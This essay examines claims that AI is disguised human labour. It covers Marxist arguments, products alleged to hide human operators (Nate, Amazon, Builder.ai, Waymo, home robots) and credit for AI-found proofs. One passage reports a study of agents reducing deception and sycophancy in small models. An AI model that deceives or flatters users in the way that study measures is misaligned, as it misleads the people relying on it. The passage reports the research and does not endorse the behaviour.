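The fourth premise is true of a good deal of advertising, though OpenAI once thanked its annotators in print. Kirk uses Marx's idea of fetishism here, the mistake of seeing a relation between people as a property of a thing. A customer can make that mistake even if no one has lied. Kirk thinks tech executives, startup founders, government contractors and media figures also encourage it. His main evidence is that they profit from it, which gives them a motive but doesn't show what they did or intended.

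The fifth premise fails because it confuses a process with its product. A piano factory is a labour process, but the piano it makes isn't, however much skill went into it. The earlier premises do imply that companies make, check and update models through a labour process. That corrects the idea that models build themselves, but it doesn't distinguish AI from other manufactured products, such as pianos.

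A critic could defend the fifth premise by treating the developer's whole business as one continuing process, with the model as its main instrument. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* connects AI with Marx's "collective worker", the idea that a product can be the joint work of many people who each do a fragment of it. Braverman's view of the office and the shop floor fits this idea. If a developer needs annotators every week to keep its model accurate, it seems fair to count them as part of the operation. But "AI" then means a company and everyone who works for it, which is uncontroversially a labour process.

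### Does every machine hide its makers?

One objection is that this argument would make every machine a disguised labour process, since every machine contains the labour of the people who built it. A spinning machine, for example, depends on its builders' work, but nobody calls it a disguised human spinner.

Critics can reply that a model is much closer to its workers than a spinning machine was to the engineers who built it. Those engineers weren't spinning, whereas a model learns from examples of the work it will do. Braverman compared numerical control to a player piano, which follows holes in a paper roll. If the roll records a real performance, the music owes more to the pianist than to the carpenter who made the case. A model trained on a lawyer's memos may depend on her work in a similar way, although it can also write memos she never wrote. This is a good reason to credit the lawyer,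 and perhaps to pay her again, but no reason to think she is working when the model writes a memo.

A related objection is that one activity can depend on another without being a form of it. Baking depends on farming, for example, but is not a kind of farming. Some systems, though, need people while they run as well as beforehand. Ekbia, Nardi and Sabanovic (2015) studied social robots, which are built to interact with people, and concluded that human labour was critically needed for "any meaningful operation of these systems". If a robot does nothing useful without someone attending to it, it is wrong to call it autonomous. Critics would need similar evidence that language models depend on people while running, and the work of contractors who ranked answers before release doesn't show this.

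The difference between work before release and work during use also matters for quantity. A hidden operator has to work again for every customer, while a developer can use one set of annotations to produce any number of answers:

average human time per answer = (human time before release ÷ number of answers) + human time during each answer

The table compares three invented systems, in which an operator takes five minutes to write an answer and data workers spend 100,000 hours, or 6 million minutes, preparing a model.

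| Invented system | Average over 1,000 answers | Over 1 million answers | Over 1 billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden operator writes every answer | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Model answers alone | 6,000 minutes | 6 minutes | 0.4 seconds |
| Model answers, but an operator writes 1 in 20 | 6,000 minutes | 6.25 minutes | 15 seconds |

The model that works alone saves no labour until it has given 1.2 million answers. Until then, by Marx's test, the work has only moved from operators to data workers. After that, the saving grows with every answer. How often people step in also matters. In the third system, an operator writes one answer in twenty, and after a billion answers, those account for nearly all of the human time.

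Some Marxists accept this point about reuse. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Accumulation*, Timcke classifies trained models as fixed capital, equipment that a company uses through many rounds of production. He writes that serving more users takes minimal extra labour or energy. His claim about labour is more convincing than the one about energy, since he also cites a projection that data centres will account for more than a fifth of the growth in electricity demand in advanced economies by 2030.

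Critics can fairly answer that developers need human work more than once. Meta collected new comparisons every week while it was training Llama 2, and a developer that wants a better model may need more. Suppose the developer in the table has to buy another 100,000 hours of data work every month, and its model gives a billion answers a month. The average then stays at about 0.4 seconds of human work per answer instead of falling towards zero. The developer would always depend on human work, but the model would still do almost all of the work when a customer asks a question.

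Two parts of the critics' case are consistent with this arithmetic. The number of data workers can rise while the human time in each answer falls, if people use the model enough, so Gray and Suri could be right about continuing demand. Hours are also a poor measure of influence. A few people might spend an afternoon deciding how a chatbot should respond to someone who is suicidal, and their decision could affect millions of conversations.

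### Marxists who take the automation seriously

James Steinhoff's *Automation & Autonomy* (2021), a study of work in the AI industry, argues that new technologies make capital more independent of labour, which is nearly the opposite of what writers who see AI as people in disguise conclude. Steinhoff argues mainly against other Marxists, who thought that people working with information were escaping their employers' control because their knowledge and cooperation had become so valuable. He found that AI companies kept firm control over their workers, and he thinks others mistook the increasing automation of work for workers' growing autonomy.

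He also applies this to the people who build AI. DigiLabour's interview with him, *Marxism and Work in the AI Industry*, mentions his interest in automated machine learning, software that makes some of the design choices engineers would otherwise make by hand. *Inhuman Power* (2019), which he wrote with Nick Dyer-Witheford and Atle Mikkola Kjøsen, asks whether capitalism could continue with machines in place of human workers.

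The dispute matters in practice for the left. If AI will always need human workers, those workers could stop it by going on strike. If owners can automate those jobs too, a strike may only give them a reason to do it sooner, and a movement that had counted on this power would be in trouble.

Kirk agrees with the critics about present systems, but he can imagine future AI that does even the hidden work itself. Dependence on human work would then belong only to a certain stage of AI's development. Pasquinelli answers that society keeps changing and automation always has to catch up. That may be true, but catching up could take a great many paid annotators or hardly any. Steinhoff's side has a gap too, since automating some of an engineer's choices doesn't show that the rest will be automated. Only evidence about how much human work developers still use can settle the question, and Marx's writings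 can't provide that evidence for either side.

### Credit, pay and ownership

The moral case doesn't depend on any of this. A roofer is owed her wages even though the roof stays up without her. Kirk wants recognition, fair wages, mental health protections and union representation for data workers. Nardi and Ekbia ask whether people whose labour supports a company should have a share in running it. Casilli, in his evidence in Spain, discussed a proposal to make companies disclose how many people work on their AI, what they do and in what conditions. Someone could support all of these and still think AI is a machine in every ordinary sense.

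Successful automation might even strengthen the workers' claim. A person who helps train her replacement is paid by the hour for something the buyer may use for years. A developer could reply that people who build factories also get wages instead of a share of the output, that the workers agreed to the pay, and that investors bear the loss if the model fails. How much the workers' agreement matters depends partly on what other work was available and what they knew about the job.

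Each person's contribution is also hard to measure. InstructGPT would probably have come out nearly the same if one of its 40 or so contractors had not taken part, but it would have been much worse if none of them had. Data workers therefore have a reason to bargain as a group, since a royalty based on each person's separate effect on the model would pay them next to nothing.

The people who wrote the training text object for a different reason. Most of them never sold anything to an AI company. Paying each of them for a tiny share of a model might cost more to administer than it paid out. Some may prefer licences negotiated by publishers or a tax that benefits everyone. Kirk would go further and bring digital infrastructure under collective ownership, but that is a much larger step than raising annotators' pay and needs a separate defence.

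Credit is easier to give than money or ownership, because identifying who worked on a model doesn't require settling a theory of value. In 2020, OpenAI gave credit by listing names.

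## Which products sold as automatic were run by people?

Whether people stand in for the machine while the customer waits is something to check product by product.

An app that turns photographs of receipts into an expenses claim could rely on workers in several ways. They could type in every receipt, or only the crumpled ones that the software can't read. They could correct the software's mistakes the next day, or they could have typed up a million receipts last year to train it. One way to tell these arrangements apart is to ask what would happen to the app if all the workers resigned.

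| What people do | What happens if they all leave |
|---|---|
| The whole task | The product stops working |
| Take over hard cases | The product fails on hard cases |
| Check results afterwards | Mistakes stay in the results |
| Record demonstrations for later training | Today's product works as before, but may improve more slowly |

Only the arrangement in which people do the whole task is plainly a disguise. Tubaro and colleagues called these workers imitators. A company can still mislead customers about the other arrangements, most easily by understating how often people step in.

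### Nate's automation rate

The case closest to Kempelen's chess machine is the shopping app Nate, though no court had decided the fraud case against its founder as of June 2026. Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 and marketed the app as a way to "skip the checkout". A shopper who liked a pair of shoes on any retail site would tap "buy", and AI would supposedly pick the size, enter the address and card details, and place the order. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Saniger with fraud in April 2025, alleging in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines were placing the orders by hand.

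The alleged victims are investors, who put more than $40 million into Nate. The SEC (2025), the US markets regulator, alleges in a parallel civil case that Saniger told one investor the app was more than 90 per cent automated. Prosecutors say the true rate was "effectively zero". Nate had bought AI software and hired data scientists to develop it, but prosecutors say the software could never complete purchases consistently. They also say that Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees to keep the rate secret. The SEC alleges that he had engineers standing by to complete test purchases during demonstrations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

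The Information, a technology news site, questioned Nate's use of AI in June 2022. *The First Real Test* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, quotes Saniger's reply that Nate used "humans-in-the-loop" only for payment risks, data labelling, training and certain "edge cases". That would be a fair description if the app completed nine purchases in ten by itself, but not if its automation rate was zero and people handled every purchase.

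Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, and Quinn Emanuel describe the case as the first of its kind to head towards trial instead of a settlement. If the dashboard shows what prosecutors say it does, Nate will fit both the stand-in claim and the concealment claim, and the dashboard will be an internal record of a kind outsiders rarely see.

### Amazon's shops without checkouts

Amazon's Just Walk Out system let customers pick up their shopping and leave, and billed them afterwards. An Amazon executive compared the technology to "magic" in September 2023. A few months earlier, The Information had reported that more than 1,000 people worked on it in mid-2022, including reviewers in India. The story went viral in April 2024, when Amazon was removing the system from its larger grocery shops. By then, many people were repeating a version in which workers in India watched shoppers live on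 camera.

*Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV* reports that Amazon called this version "erroneous", and Amazon was probably right. The workers seem to have reviewed video after the event to bill customers correctly, and they also labelled video for training. Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Amazon hits back at media reports* quotes Amazon's defence that human reviewers are common in any AI system "that places a high value on accuracy".

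That defence is weaker because reviews were common. *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, published by DeepLearning.AI, cites The Information's figure of about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in mid-2022, against a target of 20 to 50. At that rate, review was an ordinary part of producing a bill, though not the whole task. Nobody has published how long a review took. People were doing much less work than a cashier would if each review took ten seconds, but possibly more if it took five minutes.

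Cost may explain Amazon's retreat from large shops, which many people read as an admission that the technology was fake. Dilip Kumar, who co-invented Just Walk Out, told Fortune (2024) that smart shopping carts would always be cheaper, because their cost depends on the number of shoppers, while Just Walk Out's depends on the floor area it covers. Amazon kept selling the system to other retailers for small shops, where people buy only a few things.

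### The 700 engineers at Builder.ai

Builder.ai promised to make ordering software "as easy as ordering pizza", with help from an AI tool called Natasha. It raised more than $450 million and went bankrupt in 2025. News outlets around the world then reported that Natasha was actually 700 engineers in India. People Matters' *AI fraud*, a typical example, describes engineers writing code by hand while clients and investors believed an AI assistant was doing it all.

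Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, interviewed several people who had worked at Builder.ai. In *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* (2025), he reports that the story of engineers posing as an AI was untrue. The company had built a real code generator on top of Claude and other companies' models. Orosz also points out that building a system in which hundreds of developers pretended to be an AI would have been silly in 2024. Customers expect code within seconds, and by then a commercial model could supply it far more cheaply than a hidden engineer.

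His sources had a reason to defend their own work, but they also knew what they had built, and the economic argument doesn't depend on trusting them. So the claim that engineers impersonated a chatbot is very probably false. A separate claim, that human developers wrote much of the software customers ordered, could be true even though Natasha was real. Whether that was deceptive depends on what the company told its customers about those developers. Builder.ai may have oversold its automation, but it is a poor example of people posing as a machine, despite often being cited as one.

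### Who helps a robotaxi?

Waymo calls its cars "fully autonomous". Its chief safety officer disclosed at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of the staff who help those cars work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Senator Edward Markey had just asked seven companies how their remote staff work.

All seven companies use remote staff, mostly to advise. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can suggest how to deal with situations such as an unusual road closure, but can't steer or brake. Waymo gave a similar answer, and said it had a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph but had never used it outside training. But Tesla's staff may drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, as a last resort.

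None of the companies would say how often people step in. Waymo called the figure a trade secret in its letter, and added that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests for help before anyone answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, accuses the companies of hiding how autonomous their vehicles really are.

Waymo's published figures show that its remote assistants cannot be driving the cars. According to Waymo (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February, for 3,000 cars that made over 400,000 trips and drove over four million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, so each would have to drive 340 miles every hour to cover that distance. Even if they were busy every minute, they could give each trip less than two minutes of attention on average.

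The two-minute limit allows ten requests of ten seconds each, so it doesn't show whether a typical trip needs no help or needs it repeatedly. A few seconds of advice can also decide what a car does. Federal investigators found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. The car followed this advice even though the companies all say that their cars ignore unsafe advice.

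Waymo's staffing will give outsiders another clue to how much its cars depend on people. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that the company had roughly 4,000 cars in October and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. At February's ratio of assistants to cars, the larger fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty. If Waymo manages with 150, its cars will need much less human help than they did in February.

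### The operator in the headset

NEO, a humanoid home robot from 1X, costs about $20,000. An operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) ("Humanoids have finally come to our apartments, but with one awkward catch"). In July, Vargas (2026) praised its touch-sensitive hands in *Home robots can already walk* but thought it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

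When an operator makes every movement, the person is doing the whole task and the robot is a remote-controlled tool. This deceives a buyer only if the buyer doesn't know about the operator. The company can also record the session and use it as a demonstration to train the robot. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a "robot puppeteer" who performs such demonstrations without serving customers. He can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee so that humanoids can learn to do it.

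Videos are little help in telling whether a person is controlling a robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten videos from six robot makers in October. Three, all from the company Figure, were labelled autonomous. One was partly labelled, five had no label, and the reviewers could not check the last. The labels are the makers' own claims, so they don't prove autonomy. A missing label doesn't prove that someone was steering either, since the maker Unitree labels some of its posts as autonomous and leaves others unlabelled.

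Arithmetic also can't rule out operators for humanoid robots, although it does for Waymo's driving. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that makers shipped 16,500 humanoids worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. Giving each one a full-time operator would take 16,500 people, which would be expensive but possible. Many of these robots surely run without an operator, but buyers need to see them work unaided on a task the maker didn't choose.

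### Could people be writing a chatbot's answers?

For the big chatbots, the same sum comes out very differently. OpenAI put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. Suppose a person could read each message and type a reply in one minute:

people needed = messages per day × minutes per message ÷ minutes in a working day

With an eight-hour day, that is 2.5 billion × 1 ÷ 480, or about 5.2 million people typing every day of the year. If they had weekends off, OpenAI would need 7.3 million. Paying them $2 an hour would cost about $30 billion a year. If traffic has doubled since then, these figures double.

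One minute is also generous. A fast typist would need about four minutes just to type a 300-word answer, while ChatGPT can produce one in seconds, in any of dozens of languages. Adding staff wouldn't close that gap, because ten people can't type one answer ten times as fast.

A weaker possibility is that people answer only a few of the messages. Answering one per cent would take 52,000 people, which a large company could afford. But they would still be too slow, and they would have to keep the work secret. Nate allegedly hid only hundreds of contractors, and reporters were asking about them within a few years.

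The best evidence that a language model can write fluent answers without human help is a test that anyone with a good enough computer can run. Meta released Llama 2 for download, so a user can disconnect the computer from the internet, ask the model a question and still get an answer. The test doesn't rule out that some companies put a person behind a chat window. Nobody could have run such a test on Nate, because the app worked only through the company's own systems.

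Nate and ChatGPT also differ in volume and speed. If an online purchase takes five minutes by hand, 300 people can complete nearly 29,000 a day, which is plenty for a start-up, and a shopper may not notice the delay. Nate's investors could watch an order go through without learning whether a person or software had placed it. The case is a good reason to doubt a young company's automation rate until someone independent has seen the records, but it is not evidence about systems that answer billions of messages, each within seconds.

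The calculation rules out hidden human writers behind the large chatbots, but not behind every product built on them. A start-up that sells "AI-written" legal memos, delivers them the next morning and gets 50 orders a day would need only about 19 lawyers to write them all by hand, at three hours per memo. Its customers would be right to ask who writes the memos, even though the model it claims to use could produce a draft by itself.

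## How much human work lies behind results credited to AI?

A start-up could hire lawyers to write its "AI" memos, but when AI solves a mathematical problem that has been open for decades, the company can't have hired someone to type out the proof, because nobody had found one. Critics therefore have to point to other human work behind the result. Someone chose the problem, someone may have suggested how to attack it, and many people wrote the mathematics that the model learned from.

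### Six questions about a result

An audit of a result can take these contributions one at a time.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Who chose the problem? | A list of every problem tried, including the failures |
| Who supplied the method? | The prompts, and the earlier papers that the result uses |
| Who built the tools? | The software and libraries behind the result |
| Who steered the search? | A dated record of everything people told the model |
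| Who checked the answer? | The names of the checkers and the tests they used |
| Who wrote the earlier work and the training problems? | Citations, and records of the training data and who was paid for it |

If a person supplied the method or kept correcting the search, the machine did less than a reader would assume from the headline. Relying on tools and earlier work doesn't reduce its credit in the same way, because human researchers rely on them too. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed a theorem of Ken Ribet's, but Wiles still gets the credit for the proof.

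Some mathematicians already ask for this kind of evidence. In First Proof, mathematicians from universities including Stanford and Columbia set AI systems ten problems that were not in their training data. OpenAI said it had solved six. Anthropic (2026), one of OpenAI's competitors, said the details of how the problems were solved "matter a lot". According to *DeepMind and OpenAI autonomously tackle First Proof*, anyone entering the public track must submit the whole conversation between person and model, along with its cost or token count. Readers can then see whether the person typed one sentence or spent two days correcting the model.

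### The Navier–Stokes solution

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours.

The Clay Mathematics Institute made the Navier–Stokes problem one of its seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. OpenAI explains in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its staff heard a rumour on 1 September that two of the seven had been solved, and set the new model to work on all those still open. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. In two versions, the agents had to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and in two others, that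 it can break down.

OpenAI's staff also set the agents some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these in about 50 hours, showing that solutions to the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down. The staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and showed them the Euler result. Later they used Codex, the company's coding tool, to pass the best ideas from each group to the others, including the group that found the proof. GPT-6 Astra, a released model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

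People clearly steered this search, and moving the agents after the Euler result probably mattered a good deal. But OpenAI says the ideas it passed around were the agents' own. Its staff also can't have followed the work closely. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, or some 98 billion words. Reading them all in 88 hours, at 250 words a minute, would have taken about 74,000 people working without a break. Quanta Magazine calls the agents "autonomous" and also says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents did the mathematics under human direction.

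OpenAI's executives put the cost of the search in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share $6.5 million. At an assumed $150,000 each, that share would pay 43 mathematicians for a year.

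The method is harder to attribute. Scientific American credits the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the idea of using an outside force to break the equations. Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, took up their approach about a year earlier with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. On 15 August, with a lot of help from language models, they used it to prove that the Euler equations with a force can break down. Buckmaster says OpenAI sent its first prompt after information about this unpublished work had reached the company. He also says he doesn't know how its model found the proof and isn't accusing anyone.

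OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before its authors released it, and it recognises that they were first to solve the forced Euler problem. It also said it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI said that what Buckmaster typed into its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. If so, the August breakthrough, which came only three weeks before OpenAI's proof, did not reach the model through training.

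OpenAI did not need the rumour to try a version with an outside force, because the official problem includes one, but knowing that other people had succeeded that way would still have been a valuable hint. OpenAI says it gave agents every version of the problem and realised only later whose work the rumour was about. A dated record of its prompts would show when the forced version became the favourite. OpenAI says it offered to show all the prompts to Buckmaster and Alpöge, but publishing them would let everyone else judge too.

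Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa could make the simpler complaint that OpenAI's announcement doesn't name them, though it names Buckmaster and Alpöge, who were following their approach. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet, where earlier papers on the subject were presumably easy to find. An announcement doesn't have to list every source, but far more people will read it than will read the proof.

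### What is left for people to check

Most proof checking is now done in Lean. In November 2026 Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean code. One person reading a line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it.

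Lean checks that a proof establishes the theorem written in the code, but people still have to check that this is the theorem that was announced. This mattered for the proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, which OpenAI announced in October. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and proving that it is mathematically well defined is half of another Millennium problem. Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, agreed to review the proof.

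In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. In a statement three weeks earlier, Douglas and colleagues had described the main job as comparing the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. This was skilled human work, and without it nobody could have been confident that OpenAI had proved what it announced. But the committee was testing a finished proof, not supplying missing steps.

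On 6 October, a month before the committee finished, OpenAI posted 722 papers with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, far more than any committee could review. Fewer than half came with any Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide to what such code establishes. Three of the papers without code have already been retracted because of a sign error. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who posts under that name, quotes the guide's finding that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers is about Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, and its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything.

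Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton think checking is the smaller part of the problem. They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticising and reusing it. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton say the October release floods that process, because human attention can't keep up with unlimited machine output. OpenAI's models took three hours per result on average. If an expert needed a 40-hour week to understand each of the 722 papers, reading them all would take more than 14 working years.

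By Marx's test, automation that only moved work from finding proofs to reading them would save no labour. But nobody has to read all 722 papers for their theorems to be true. Mathematicians may want to read them because the machine succeeded, so their reading can't be the hidden cause of that success. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that people who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, and he counts this as a reason to keep human understanding central. He adds that someone could also leave the understanding to AI. DeMillo and Lipton would say that leaving it to AI gives up what mathematics is for. They may be right, but their objection is to automating mathematics, so it makes sense only if the automation is real.

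### How much help did the model need?

The clearest case of a machine working alone involves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some set of yes-or-no choices satisfies every condition in a list, when each condition can be satisfied in three ways. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of choices. Many other results relied on this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted it. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input.

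"No human input" describes only the search. People defined 3-SAT and stated the hypothesis about 25 years ago, and the model learned what counts as an algorithm from their papers. A brilliant graduate student who found the same algorithm would also have relied on this earlier work. For the core algorithm, the model both supplied the method and steered the search, which are the contributions that bear most directly on automation.

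In the next case, people did most of their work after the discovery. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links whose total weight is as small as possible, such as the shortest total length of cable that joins a group of towns. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method that finds such a tree without making random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. Finding such a method had been an open problem for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", as Aaronson quotes them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify what GPT-6.2 Astra had produced.

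The three academics' account is good evidence because it runs against their interests. Academics build careers on having ideas, so these three had little reason to credit a machine with theirs. An AI company has the opposite incentive when it describes how independently its own model worked. The paper also shows that readers can infer little about who had the ideas from the human names at the top, and they can infer no more from a company's name.

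It is harder to tell how much human work lies behind Google DeepMind's result on class groups. In the whole numbers, 6 can be factored into primes only as 2 × 3, but in some larger number systems it can be factored in more than one way. A class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. In the 1980s Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted how often different class groups should appear, and in December 2026 DeepMind proved one case of their conjecture. A team of AI agents did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026).

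"Guided" could mean that Pagano picked the theorem and told the agents to keep going, or that he saw which approach would work and they filled in the details. The word is just as ambiguous when used of a doctoral supervisor. The computer check of the main theorems doesn't show who had the idea, because the result would be the same either way.

| Result | Who found the main argument | What people are known to have done |
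|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI's agents | Chose versions of the problem, moved agents and passed ideas between groups |
| Yang–Mills | An OpenAI model | Tested whether the theorem matched the claim |
| 3-SAT | A Claude model | Nothing for the core algorithm |
| Minimum spanning trees | GPT-6.2 Astra | Verified, simplified and clarified |
| Class groups | Gemini agents with Pagano | Guided the agents |

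### Missing credit and missing automation

The Yang–Mills committee accepted that the machine's proof was correct, but its second criticism was that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited". This omission does not prove that AI is disguised labour, because a human author who left out the same citations would also have wronged the people whose work the proof built on, and nobody would doubt who wrote the paper.

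The reverse can also happen. Suppose a mathematician supplies every important idea, a model writes out the details, and the company thanks her by name but announces that its AI worked autonomously. She has been credited, but the claim about the machine is false. Better citations would correct a failure to credit people, but only a record of who directed the search would expose a false claim of autonomy.

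In June 2026, before any of these results, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) stated that AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The declaration is right that models often fail to cite the work they draw on, and that press releases tend to play down what people did earlier. These omissions do practical harm, because universities hire and fund mathematicians largely on credit for results, and students have the least credit to lose. But "does not replace" is true only of earlier labour. A model produced the core of the 3-SAT algorithm, replacing the person who would otherwise have had to think of it.

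The October papers list only "OpenAI" as their author. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, objects in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) that the mathematicians OpenAI hired produced these results anonymously, and he calls the decision clearly intentional. It surely was, but the reason is less clear. OpenAI may have thought that no employee did enough to count as an author, or it may have preferred readers to think about the model. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell whether the unnamed employees contributed mathematics or only ran the model.

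AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by outside mathematicians whom OpenAI consulted, describes the norm in mathematics that authors should understand their argument, verify it and take full responsibility for it. Perhaps nobody can do that for a proof that a model found and a computer checked. Adding an employee's name would formally satisfy this norm but might mislead readers about who understood the proof. A list of what each person did would be more accurate. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), by 32 mathematicians, recommends crediting people for taking part in large collaborations.

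### Code and research inside the AI companies

The human share of the work is harder to see in building AI than in a proof, because building AI has no definite end. Google DeepMind gave a rare figure for it in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

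The 88 per cent figure counts every change in which a person was involved at all, so telling an agent which bug to fix counts the same as rewriting half its code. It doesn't measure how much of the work people did. In a batch of 100 changes, the 88 involving people would take them a little over seven hours at five minutes each, or 176 hours at two hours each. Amazon's count of human reviews also didn't measure how much work each review took.

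DeepMind's figure shows that complete automation was still the exception, at about one change in eight. The company also reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. Nate's founder allegedly exaggerated his app's automation to attract investors, whereas DeepMind's figure is more believable because the company volunteered it even though it makes its AI look less independent. However, DeepMind also has reason to reassure people who fear that AI is already improving itself.

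In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic tested automation on a narrower kind of research. They had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

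In terms of the audit, the agents supplied the method, and people had already done much of the rest. "Well-characterized" in the title means somebody had identified each failure and found a way to measure it, so the agents could try something, look at the score and try again. Researchers have no such score when they suspect a model is misbehaving in a way nobody has identified. The result is still strong evidence against the claim that the good ideas must come from people, because here the agents' ideas beat those of experienced people.

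### Who wrote the practice problems?

The public knows little about who wrote the problems that all of these models trained on. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about its model's training, its procedure or how often it failed. The failure rate matters to the audit because 372 successes in 400 attempts would mean something different from 372 in 40,000. OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes run gives the number of messages its agents sent, but not who wrote the model's practice problems or whether anyone was paid to write them.

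AI companies employ mathematicians. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) mentions that the model's progress surprised the company's own mathematicians. Alper and colleagues say that industry has attracted mathematicians with lucrative jobs, money and computing resources while universities are short of funds. They don't say how many of these people write problems for models rather than design or test systems. Other specialists do this kind of work through contractors such as Mercor. The best-documented problem writers in mathematics are the academics behind First Proof, who wrote problems to test the companies' models, not to train them.

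Mathematics may need fewer paid problem writers than law or medicine does. Alper and colleagues explain that a computer can check formal proofs without human oversight, so developers can generate and check vast numbers of problems, some written by people and some by computers. People built much of what makes this possible. Lean proofs usually start from Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that mathematicians wrote largely as volunteers. The declaration says developers train models on such libraries and on published papers.

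A single definition in Mathlib may have taken someone an afternoon to write, and models can now use it in millions of practice proofs. That person has a good claim to be thanked, and perhaps to be asked first. Developers have not said in their announcements so far whether they also pay many people to write new problems, though their accounts could show this.

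## What share of an AI developer's spending goes to people?

The cost breakdowns published so far put compute at between 50 and 70 per cent of a developer's spending. The rest goes to employees, data workers, advertising, lawyers and much else. The breakdowns don't list separately what developers pay people to write problems and rank answers, though developers' accounts could show it.

### How outsiders work out the costs

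The best figures come from companies preparing an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, because they have to publish accounts. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published theirs before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic followed in October with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document US regulators require. Companies can face serious legal penalties for misleading investors in these documents, so the totals are probably right. But companies choose most of the spending categories, and few investors ask how much was spent on data work.

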